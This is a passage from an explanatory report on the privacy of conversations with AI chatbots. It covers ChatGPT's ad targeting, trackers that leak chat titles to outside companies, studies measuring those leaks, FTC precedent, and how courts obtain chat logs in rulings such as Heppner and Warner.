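If she wrote "I've had a bottle of wine and I'm leaving to pick him up now", the danger to her child and to other drivers would be imminent and credible. OpenAI's wording about harm to others would cover it, although the company designed the procedure mainly for violence. But a drive to school may take ten minutes, and the target even for trusted-contact reviews is to finish within an hour, so only the assistant's reply could reach her in time. The assistant could urge her not to drive and help her write a message asking another parent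 to collect him.

If she wrote instead that her son would be better off without her, the software should treat it as a possible sign of suicide risk, and ChatGPT would offer a crisis line. If she had named her sister as a trusted contact, and a reviewer agreed that the risk was serious, her sister would get a message asking her to check in on the mother. The message would not mention the drinking or the drive, so the mother could decide whether to tell her sister about them.

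## Advertising and third-party trackers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its software uses people's conversations to choose the ads, which is a new use of the conversations inside the company, but OpenAI promises that advertisers never see the conversations. Many chatbot websites also contain trackers, which are pieces of code from outside companies, such as Google and Meta, that measure how people use the site. Trackers can disclose a conversation to new recipients by sending its title or even its text to those companies.

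### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Ads appear below ChatGPT's replies on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, they do not appear on more expensive plans, on business or education accounts, in temporary chats, or on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Go costs $8 a month in the US, so some paying customers see ads too (Zoltan, 2026, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*). Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

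An advertiser on ChatGPT supplies the ad, a bid and "context hints", which describe the conversations where the ad might be relevant. A family-law firm might write "parents asking how courts decide custody". OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* recommends describing "a real user need" and making separate ad groups for different audiences. The hints guide matching, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear only in the conversations they describe.

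When a user sends a message, OpenAI's system compares the current chat with the hints, the ad and the page it links to. It also considers the user's language and general location. If personalization is on, it can also draw on past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Personalization is on by default where OpenAI offers it, according to Zoltan, and users can turn it off. OpenAI doesn't yet offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes terms, probably the European ones, under which OpenAI will ask users before personalized ads begin.

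If several ads fit, they compete in what OpenAI's guide for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The guide doesn't include a formula. In a common version, the system multiplies each bid by an estimate of the ad's relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

> score = bid × relevance
>
> price = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

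Suppose a law firm bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a meal-kit company bids $6 with a relevance of 0.5. The law firm wins because its bid multiplied by its relevance is 3.6, compared with 3.0 for the meal-kit company. It pays 3.0 / 0.9, or about $3.33, if the user clicks. Better information about users helps OpenAI choose ads that they will click, so a personal detail can be worth money to OpenAI even if no advertiser learns it. OpenAI promotes this advantage to businesses, telling them that "people share richer context" in ChatGPT.

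Advertisers receive the total number of views and clicks, and any messages that users choose to send them through an ad. OpenAI promises not to give advertisers users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations.

### How the rules changed in 2026

OpenAI at first kept ads out of all chats about medical, legal and financial advice. In April it stopped blocking ads in these chats by default but still kept them out of "sensitive conversations", according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). A general question about how mortgages work could now carry an ad, but a conversation about losing one's home should not. In August, OpenAI's February announcement still contained the promise that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

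OpenAI also widened the range of advertisers it accepts. In the US it now considers, case by case, health insurers, hospitals, medical testing companies, sellers of dietary supplements, and banks offering credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Licensed lawyers have been able to advertise there since August. OpenAI still bans ads for alcohol, gambling, dating and debt settlement, and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions".

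In May, OpenAI opened a website where US businesses could buy ads directly and pay by the click (Search Engine Roundtable, *Official*, 2026). By late October, ads were running in 89 countries.

#### Uploaded contact lists

Advertisers can also upload lists of people they want to reach or avoid. Observers first noticed this option in May and saw it more widely in July, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*. A list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising IDs that identify Android phones. OpenAI matches the list with its users, and the advertiser can then limit an ad to the matched users or bid up to ten times as much to reach them.

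Cox (*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, 2026) tested ChatGPT's ad system by buying two ads that warned users "ChatGPT isn't private" and linked to his report on the contractors who read chats. He suspected few users knew advertisers could target them by email address or phone number. OpenAI told him it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear.

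An advertiser can't use this system to single out one person. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a list to match at least 25,000 users before an ad can target it. The minimum still applies after exclusions, so an advertiser can't upload 25,000 names and then use a second list to exclude all but one. A former husband trying to find out what the mother in the example disclosure tells ChatGPT therefore couldn't target her alone.

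### What other providers do

Meta shows no ads inside Meta AI, but since 16 December 2025 it has used people's conversations with the assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Users can't turn this off, though they can exclude WhatsApp chats by not linking WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. Meta doesn't do this in the European Union, the UK or South Korea.

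Meta promised not to base ads on conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics. That would cover the mother's drinking. The topics Meta named don't include divorce, debt or wrongdoing, so the promise gives less protection to a question about custody.

ChatGPT's ads at least appear where the user is already discussing the subject. But Meta moves information from a private conversation to a social network, where the mother might be scrolling beside a colleague when an ad for a custody lawyer appears. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, and other organisations urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to stop Meta's plan before it took effect.

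The table shows each provider's position in early December 2026, mostly from Zoltan's survey of the companies' own pages.

| | Ads in the chat | What chats can influence | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free and Go | Ads in ChatGPT, from the current chat and, with personalization, earlier ones | Turn off personalization, pay for a higher plan or accept lower limits |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Ads in Copilot, from the current chat and, with personalization, chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | Turn off personalization |
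| Google AI Mode | Yes, in some countries | Ads in Search, from the query and, with personalization, Google's ad profile | Turn off personalization |
| Gemini app | No | Nothing by default | Don't connect Gemini chats to AI Mode |
| Meta AI | No | Ads on Facebook and Instagram | None, except for unlinked WhatsApp accounts |
| Claude | No | Nothing | None needed |

Some of these positions may not last. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Google has made no such pledge for Gemini, and a job advertisement reported on 1 December was for someone to bring ads to the app.

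### The promise about sensitive topics

OpenAI tells users that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, including politics and physical or mental health. Its policy for advertisers is less sweeping, excluding "certain conversations" that involve hardship or vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, urgent legal trouble, serious financial hardship or a sensitive health condition in the family. OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation, so a passing reference may not be enough to keep ads out.

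The mother's message about her relapse and the drive to school should qualify on three grounds, since it concerns her health, her distress and possible neglect of a child. The next day, she might ask for a week of packed lunches and add that the recipes should be easy because she is trying not to drink. OpenAI may treat this as a conversation about lunch, even though to her it contains the same secret.

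A filter will also make mistakes. In an invented example, 50,000 of 1 million chats are sensitive, and the filter misses 4% of those. The number of sensitive chats in which ads are eligible is then:

> 50,000 × 4% = 2,000

Only some eligible chats get an ad. The search-marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and found ads on about 26% of them, according to Search Engine Journal. At that rate, about 500 of the 2,000 people would see an ad beside something they had told ChatGPT in confidence. The real figure might be lower, because advertisers have less reason to bid on personal disclosures than on questions about products.

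The definition of "sensitive" can affect how many chats are eligible for ads more than the filter's accuracy does. Suppose 50,000 chats refer to a sensitive topic, and the filter misses 4% of the chats it is meant to exclude. If the definition covers all 50,000, then 2,000 are eligible for ads. If OpenAI instead allows ads in the 10,000 that mention the topic only in passing, the filter misses 1,600 of the other 40,000, and 11,600 are eligible in total. A more accurate filter would still leave the 10,000 eligible, because the definition doesn't cover them.

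OpenAI also loses money when the filter blocks ads in ordinary chats. Suppose it wrongly blocks them in 3% of the 950,000 chats that aren't sensitive, or 28,500. If a stricter setting halved the number of sensitive chats the filter misses to 1,000 but doubled the number of ordinary chats it blocks to 57,000, OpenAI would give up ads in another 28,500 ordinary chats to keep them out of 1,000 more sensitive ones. Without the filter's error rates, users can't check how OpenAI makes this trade-off. OpenAI acknowledges that "no review system is perfect" and promises to investigate misplaced ads.

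SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of prompts in its healthcare category, but these were commercial queries, which could include comparisons of electric toothbrushes. The figure therefore doesn't show that the filter fails. Search Engine Journal notes that the data can't be used to determine whether ads appeared in the conversations OpenAI promises to protect. A proper test would use invented intimate disclosures, some direct and some made in passing, and count the ads beside each.

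The promise also covers only where ads appear. In its answers to users, OpenAI doesn't promise that a sensitive chat won't influence an ad shown later beside a harmless one. With personalization and memory on, the mother's late-night message could in principle affect an ad she sees while planning a birthday party. She can prevent this by turning off "Past chats and memory" in the ad settings.

### What a click tells an advertiser

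OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, but an advertiser can learn more when somebody clicks on its ad. For example, a law firm that chooses custody as its ad's topic can add the label "custody" to the web address that the ad opens. OpenAI allows such labels so that advertisers can measure their traffic. The label stays in the address after the click, so the firm can tell that the visitor probably came from a conversation about custody.

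How probable this is depends on the matching. Suppose 100,000 chats are eligible for the firm's ad and 1,000 of them are about custody. The ad appears in 30% of the custody chats and 0.3% of the others, and 3% of people click on it in the custody chats, compared with 1% elsewhere. Then:

> clicks from custody chats = 1,000 × 30% × 3% = 9
>
> clicks from other chats = 99,000 × 0.3% × 1% ≈ 3
>
> chance that a click came from a custody chat ≈ 9 / (9 + 3) = 75%

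Before the click, the firm would have put the chance at 1%. The real matching of ads to prompts may be looser than this, since SE Ranking found that about 14% of the ads it saw were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one. The firm also doesn't know who the visitor is until she fills in a contact form or logs in.

Anyone who clicks on an ad for a custody lawyer knowingly reveals an interest in custody. But if the hint is more specific than the ad, she may reveal more than she realizes. The ad might offer only a "free first consultation", while the hint describes parents who fear losing custody because of their drinking. If OpenAI accepted such a hint, a visitor would tell the firm about her drinking just by clicking on the ad. ChatGPT's "About this ad" option explains why a user is seeing an ad, but she would have to open it before clicking. OpenAI could remove much of this risk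 by rejecting hints that describe a sensitive condition, even when the ad itself is harmless.

### Whether an ad can be improper when no advertiser reads the chat

OpenAI's best defense is that choosing an ad reveals nothing to anyone. Its software already processes the conversation to write a reply, and using a second program to pick an ad doesn't give any person access to the conversation. Fishing magazines carry ads for fishing rods, and few people think this invades their readers' privacy.

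If a drug company pays a clinic to send its patients messages about a product, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally counts the messages as marketing and requires each patient's authorization, even if the company never sees a medical record. Prescription refill reminders are among the exceptions. The rule, like the limits on how lawyers and priests may use secrets, rests on the idea that someone can misuse a confidence without disclosing it.

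The result is the same under contextual integrity, because the ad system is a new recipient in a new role. The assistant receives the mother's message to help her, but the ad system uses it to sell her something. If she is ashamed and frightened at one in the morning, she may be unusually easy to persuade. An advertiser can profit from her vulnerability without knowing its cause if the ad system chose the ad based on what she disclosed.

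The fishing magazine is a good comparison for a chat about fishing but a weaker one for personalized ads, because a magazine keeps no record of what its reader looked at last month. Zoltan makes a similar point about a shop assistant, who answers a customer's question by pointing to a shelf and forgets her when she leaves. An ad based on the current, ordinary topic is therefore easy to defend, but one based on an intimate disclosure breaks the norms that any confidant the mother might have chosen would be expected to follow.

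### How trackers pick up parts of a chat

A tracker is a piece of code that a website's owner installs, usually to measure traffic or find out whether ads work. Trackers were designed for shops and news sites, where the title of a page might be "Men's Running Shoes". On a chatbot's website, the title of the page often comes from the conversation. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how the information gets out:

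1. The chatbot's website loads the tracker's code into the user's browser.
2. After the user's first message, the assistant writes a short title for the conversation, and the website makes it the title of the page.
3. When the user sends a message or opens another chat, the tracker registers a "page view" and reads the title and the web address.
4. The tracker sends both to the company that made it, often with a cookie or another identifier that lets the company recognize the same browser later.

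The mother's chat might get the title "Drinking relapse and school run". She didn't write that title and may never have noticed it, but it summarizes her disclosure better than most sentences in the chat.

A chat's web address usually contains only a code for the conversation. The code doesn't reveal what the user wrote, but it lets a tracker recognize the same chat again. If the page is open to anyone with the link, whoever receives the address can also read the chat. You.com put the user's whole prompt in the address, so every tracker that read the address also got the prompt.

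Some trackers collect the content of the page. Session-replay tools record what appears on the screen so that developers can see where users get stuck. On two services, Microsoft's tool Clarity captured the prompt from the text box before the conversation had a title. When Bekos and colleagues deleted a conversation on Writesonic, the site sent the conversation's title to Google Analytics.

### Three studies of chatbot trackers

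Researchers published three measurements in 2026. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and searched the outgoing traffic for plain-text, encoded and scrambled copies of the prompt, the title, the web address and the user's identity.

Bekos and colleagues tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 for education, health or legal help. They asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather and finding a dentist, and asked the others more sensitive questions, such as one about anxiety and medication. They used a modified browser that recorded which piece of code read which part of the page.

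The third study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), came mainly from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. The researchers examined nine leading services on the web and on Android phones. They posed as users with a medical condition and varied the account type and the answer to the cookie banner. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports their methods and figures in detail.

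| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 | 42 | 9 |
| Conditions | Chrome, normal and private chats | US, May 2026, all cookies accepted | Spain, May 2026, cookies accepted, refused or ignored |
| Main result | 17 shared some information with outside companies; 15 shared chat addresses or codes | 21 sent titles to trackers | 6 of 9 websites and 3 of 8 Android apps sent titles, links, prompts or screenshots |
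| Text of the chat | 3 sent it to Microsoft Clarity | 9 sent the user's exact prompt | Some sent prompts or screenshots |

The totals differ because Jazlan and colleagues counted any outside company, even one that only records software errors, while Bekos and colleagues excluded most technical services and looked for the words of a title or prompt.

The best-known assistants mostly avoided the worst leaks. In the first study, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn were the only services that sent conversation text to Clarity. But Bekos and colleagues found that ChatGPT had sent conversation titles to Meta and users' email addresses to Google. OpenAI removed these trackers before the researchers finished their study, and xAI did the same for Grok.

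A service without ads can still share users' information with other companies. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude sent the user's name, email address and a page title containing a word from the prompt to Intercom, which provides its customer-support tool. Intercom isn't an advertiser, and Anthropic was among the few companies that listed most of their outside recipients. But a user asking about a pregnancy test has no reason to expect a customer-support provider to receive the word "pregnancy".

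#### Whether the companies can tell who is speaking

Bekos and colleagues found leaks on 13 general-purpose services, 11 of which also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight of them, the same company received both the address and part of the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Many websites first "hash" an email address, running it through a formula that turns it into a string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so any company that already has the mother's address can hash it and check for a match, even though the string looks anonymous.

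These studies show that information left the user's browser, but they don't show what the recipients did with it. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner criticized IMDEA's first report on the subject for overstating its case, and quoted its concession that "we do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". He argued that only Grok and some versions of Perplexity had sent links that could have opened a conversation. His criticism applies to claims that outsiders read whole chats, but not to titles and prompts that arrived as readable text. Sending that text to an advertising company can be wrong even if nobody there reads it, just as a clinic would be at fault for sending the company a patient's diagnosis.

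#### Private modes and refused cookies

Seven of the services that Jazlan and colleagues tested had a private mode, and the researchers found no content or user identities going to outside companies in those sessions. The providers describe these modes mainly as controls on storage and training, so users may not know about this benefit.

In the IMDEA study, 80.8% of the third-party services remained active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies. An active service may receive only technical data, so this figure does not measure how many leaks continued. Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, says in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* that refusing cookies helps in some cases but is not always enough. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a European-level review.

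Providers could fix most of this without giving up measurement. They could use a neutral page title such as "Chat", remove conversation codes from the addresses that trackers receive, and keep session-replay tools off pages that show conversations. After Bekos and colleagues notified the services they had tested, one of them, TheLawGPT, corrected its tracker's settings.

#### Trackers that report to OpenAI

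OpenAI also receives information from advertisers' websites. Businesses that advertise on ChatGPT can install OpenAI's tracker on their sites to find out whether an ad led to a sale. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the security researcher Buchodi (2026) found that ChatGPT can place a cookie linked to a user's account, which the browser then sends to OpenAI when the user visits advertisers' websites. On Buchodi's phone, the browser sent it from 12 commercial websites, including those of the pet shop Chewy and the ticket seller SeatGeek.

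The tracker also sends OpenAI part of the page's web address. In the wider traffic Buchodi examined, these addresses were for pages such as one about a medical condition, one about debt solutions and a form for starting a lawsuit. Zoltan reports a test in which the tracker sent OpenAI the address of a telehealth company's page on erectile dysfunction. OpenAI could therefore learn about a problem the user never mentioned to ChatGPT.

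Buchodi's test was limited to Chrome on Android, and only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the necessary link. Apple's Safari blocks such cookies. The test also did not show that OpenAI uses the visits to choose ads. But OpenAI classes the cookie as "analytics", a poor description of a cookie that tracks users' visits to shops, so people who accept analytics cookies but refuse marketing cookies still get it.

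### The tracking suits and the consent defense

Users have filed proposed class actions alleging that tracking code on OpenAI's and Perplexity's websites sent information about their conversations to third parties, according to Bekos and colleagues' summary of the complaints. The studies support the general allegation, since the researchers saw ChatGPT send titles to Meta, but a court would still have to decide whether this broke the law and whom it affected.

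Consent is the central defense in cases like these. US federal wiretapping law generally allows an outsider to receive a communication if one party consents, and a provider can argue that it was a party to its own users' chats. California's law generally requires every party's consent, so OpenAI would need to show that users agreed, for example by accepting a privacy policy or a cookie banner.

The information users agreed to share depends on how the company described it. Bekos and colleagues found references to page views, clicks and the length of visits in the policies of the services with leaks, but no acknowledgment that a page view on a chatbot can include a summary of the conversation. A tracker may therefore send a type of information that users didn't consent to share when they accepted the measurement of "page views". Some policies also stated that the company didn't share data for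 targeted advertising, which is hard to reconcile with advertising trackers receiving conversation titles.

A company might not have known what its trackers were collecting, because the trackers' default settings were designed for ordinary websites. That would make the company careless rather than deceitful, but it would also weaken its defense that users consented, since they could hardly have agreed to a data flow that the company itself hadn't noticed.

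### The BetterHelp case

The closest American precedent is the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service. BetterHelp asked new clients whether they felt depressed, had thought of suicide or took medication, and assured them that their answers would stay private. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo information such as clients' email addresses and the fact that a person had been in therapy before. BetterHelp used the information to show ads to its clients and to find similar people who might sign up. It had hashed the email addresses, but the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook could match them with users' accounts.

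BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's final order banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which also covers chatbot companies. HIPAA played little part in the case.

An email address from BetterHelp was revealing on its own because being a client suggests that a person has sought therapy. An address from ChatGPT reveals less, since it shows only that its owner uses a product with a billion monthly users. But if that address arrives with a conversation title such as "Drinking relapse and school run", it reveals more than an entry on a list of therapy clients would.

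The FTC is in the strongest position when a company breaks a promise. If a provider tells users that it keeps their conversations from advertisers and then sends conversation titles to an advertising company such as Meta, the agency has a plausible case, although the provider might answer that it shared the titles to measure traffic. Meta's use of AI chats for its own ads is harder to challenge, because Meta announced it, and a company can often avoid a deception claim by announcing an intrusive practice in advance. The FTC would have to prove either that the practice breached an earlier order against Meta or that it was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

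### The four questions and the case for free access

A confidant wouldn't have passed the mother's disclosure to an advertising company, so the trackers fail the first question. A therapist wouldn't use it to choose ads for her either, unless she had authorized that. Neither use serves her purpose in speaking. An ad for a treatment clinic might help her, but the auction favors the highest bidder for a relevant placement, which is a poor way to choose a clinic. She would do better with an unpaid recommendation from the assistant.

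The gains go mainly to the provider, the advertisers and the tracking companies. The mother risks exposure or exploitation, and her child shares some of that risk. It is less certain whether people would stop confiding if they knew. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, respondents rated advertising no worse than improving AI when the researchers changed only the purpose. But a visible ad for a custody lawyer would show users that the system had used what they said, and it might do more to stop them confiding than a policy that few people read.

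The best argument for ads is that they pay for free access. OpenAI argues that running the Free and Go plans is expensive and that ads help more people use ChatGPT. Kwesi and colleagues found that some people confide in assistants because they lack affordable professional help. If the alternative were no assistant, many of them would reasonably prefer one with ads. Reserving privacy for people who can pay $20 a month would also be unfair.

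But free access doesn't depend on using intimate disclosures for advertising. In the invented example, sensitive chats make up 5% of the total, and OpenAI already forgoes ads in nearly all of them. It could also keep sensitive chats out of personalization, reject hints about sensitive conditions and treat passing references as sensitive, while still showing ads beside recipes and travel plans. In Europe it sells ads without using past chats. These limits would reduce its income somewhat, and OpenAI could argue that each one means fewer free messages for everyone, but it would need to publish figures to make that argument convincing.

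The argument supports trackers even less. A provider may need to know how many people opened its website or bought a subscription after seeing an ad, but it can count them without sending conversation titles to Meta.

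## Chat logs as evidence in court

A court can obtain a conversation even if the user and the provider both object. Under contextual integrity, a compulsory disclosure can still be appropriate, since "with a warrant" is itself a transmission principle. Whether it is appropriate depends on who asked for the conversation, what they had to prove and how much they received.

In August 2026 *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases from the previous two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

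### How a chat reaches a court

The table lists the usual routes under US law. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand records from the other and from third parties. Lawyers make most of these demands themselves, and a judge gets involved only if somebody objects.

| Route | Who decides | Test | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized phone or laptop | A judge, unless the owner consents to a search | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Usually, when the police take the device |
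| Warrant to the provider | A judge | Probable cause | The provider may give notice, unless the law forbids it |
| Civil demand to the user | The user's side first, then a judge if they disagree | Relevance, and a burden in proportion to the case | Yes |
| Civil demand to the provider | The provider first, then a judge if anyone objects | The same, plus any law that bars the provider from disclosing | The provider may give notice |
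| Preservation order | A judge | Relevance of the data and the risk of losing it | Not necessarily |

When police read chats on a seized device, the provider isn't involved, so its policies on warrants and notice don't protect the user. Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a phone unless the owner consents. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) describes a university student who damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot, asked ChatGPT in a panic whether people might work out that he had done it, and later handed his phone to the police.

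If the police go to OpenAI instead, its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) requires a warrant for the text of conversations. A subpoena, a formal demand that often needs no judge's approval in advance, is enough for details such as the user's name. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids notice or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. The police can also ask OpenAI to keep an account's data for 90 days, then another 90, while they seek a warrant. A user who deleted a conversation during that time might not know that OpenAI still had a copy.

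In a civil case, the other side can demand chats directly from the person who wrote them, and anyone who sues over their mental health makes their most private conversations relevant. A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had damaged his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. His father had asked what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't, and in one message R.K.C. asked ChatGPT what his father meant. His lawyers later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, told the *Post* that the messages did not affect the outcome.

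A litigant can also subpoena the provider. OpenAI (2026) accepts these subpoenas only through a California court, and notifies users before disclosing data "where legally possible and appropriate". It may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user. Asking the user first is sensible, because the user knows what the conversations contain and has a reason to contest the demand.

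### How often governments ask

Providers publish counts of government requests for user data. The table draws on OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, its equivalent for late 2024 and newer totals, as well as Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* and the one before it.

| Provider and period | Requests for conversations | Accounts whose conversations it disclosed | Requests for account details only | Emergency requests |
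|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 17 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 84 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | – | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | Up to 8 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI received 75 requests for conversations in late 2025, up from 13 in late 2024 and almost double the total for the previous period. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received no requests in early 2025.

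In late 2025, OpenAI gave governments the conversations of roughly one in every ten million people who used ChatGPT each week. But these counts leave out most of the routes in the table above, including seized phones and civil lawsuits. They also leave out reports OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative. Secret national security demands appear only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for OpenAI in late 2025.

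### Whether the Constitution requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search private papers. Under the third-party doctrine, this protection generally ends when a person voluntarily gives information to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the doctrine would let police obtain a confession to a chatbot without a warrant, because the user gave it to a company. This is very close to the idea, which Nissenbaum rejects, that information shared with one recipient is "up for grabs" for all.

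The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used a court order that required less than probable cause to get 127 days of location records from the phone companies of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The justices held, five to four, that the police generally need a warrant for such records. Location records reveal a great deal about someone's life, and people create them just by carrying a phone, which is hardly optional in modern society. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

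A chat log reveals at least as much as a location history, but the user typed her messages herself, so her disclosure looks more voluntary than Carpenter's. A federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), even though an email company can read what it stores. If an assistant is like an email service, that reasoning protects chats too. But an email company carries messages to someone else, while an AI provider's own software answers them. A judge might therefore compare the provider to a friend the user confided in, and the Constitution doesn't stop a friend from repeating a confession to the police.

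The U.S. Supreme Court hasn't decided which comparison is right. OpenAI's insistence on a warrant is therefore partly company policy, which OpenAI could change. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect against a subpoena from a former husband or an employer.

### The notes Bradley Heppner made with Claude

Bradley Heppner, an executive of GWG Holdings and other companies, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on what the government might charge him with and how he might defend himself, and he later shared the contents with the lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him that November, the material they seized from his home included about 31 of these documents.

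Federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read a suspect's conversations with a public AI platform. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide whether such conversations are protected by attorney-client privilege or by the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of privilege, considering it enough that Claude isn't a lawyer. In his view, every privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. By the same reasoning, psychotherapist-patient privilege would not cover a confession to an AI assistant.

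Rakoff also found that the conversations weren't confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy. The policy let Anthropic collect users' messages and Claude's replies, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality. Rakoff added that even if some of what Heppner typed in was privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

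This second ground is more worrying for ordinary users. Rakoff relied on what the policy allowed and cited no evidence that anybody at Anthropic had read the chats or trained on them. By that reasoning, a company that reserves broad rights could deprive its users of confidentiality even if it never uses those rights. Clients and lawyers also write to each other through email companies whose policies permit disclosure to governments, and courts don't usually treat those emails as public. Rakoff answered a related comparison, with online word processors, by saying that using such software doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't explain why using the software should destroy an existing privilege.

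*Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends the ruling by arguing that telling an assistant something is more like having a conversation than taking notes, because the assistant answers. This describes fairly well how people experience assistants. It is harder to say whether the company should count as a listener, since most users are thinking only about the software.

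Heppner's lawyers also argued that he used Claude for the "express purpose" of talking to them. Rakoff found this a closer call, but the lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude, it disclaimed giving legal advice. If the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy. A federal rule protects a defendant's own notes from the government's requests in criminal discovery, but not from seizure under a search warrant, which is how agents had obtained Heppner's.

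### Rulings that protected work done with AI

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, ruled the other way. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports that the defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, or at least a list of what she was withholding. HaystackID's *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner* explains that Patti refused the demand because he treated the material as work product and also considered the demand late, irrelevant and out of proportion to the case.

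Patti ruled that Warner had not lost work-product protection by typing her material into ChatGPT. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a contrary rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment" (Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*).

A federal court in Colorado reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X* in March. In June, Justice Rhonda Fischer followed it in *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in a New York state court. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for everything that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had typed or uploaded to prepare his court filings, along with ChatGPT's replies. Fischer cancelled the subpoena but warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

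| Ruling | Who used the assistant | How the other side sought the chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Search warrant for his home | No protection |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Demand to her | Work product |
| *Morgan* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil discovery | Work product |
| *Assini* | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI | Protected as preparation for litigation |

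The Colorado court distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case, and the rules for civil cases do differ. The federal civil rule protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and someone without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's job. This work-product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because it generally survives disclosure to an outsider unless the disclosure makes an opponent likely to get the material.

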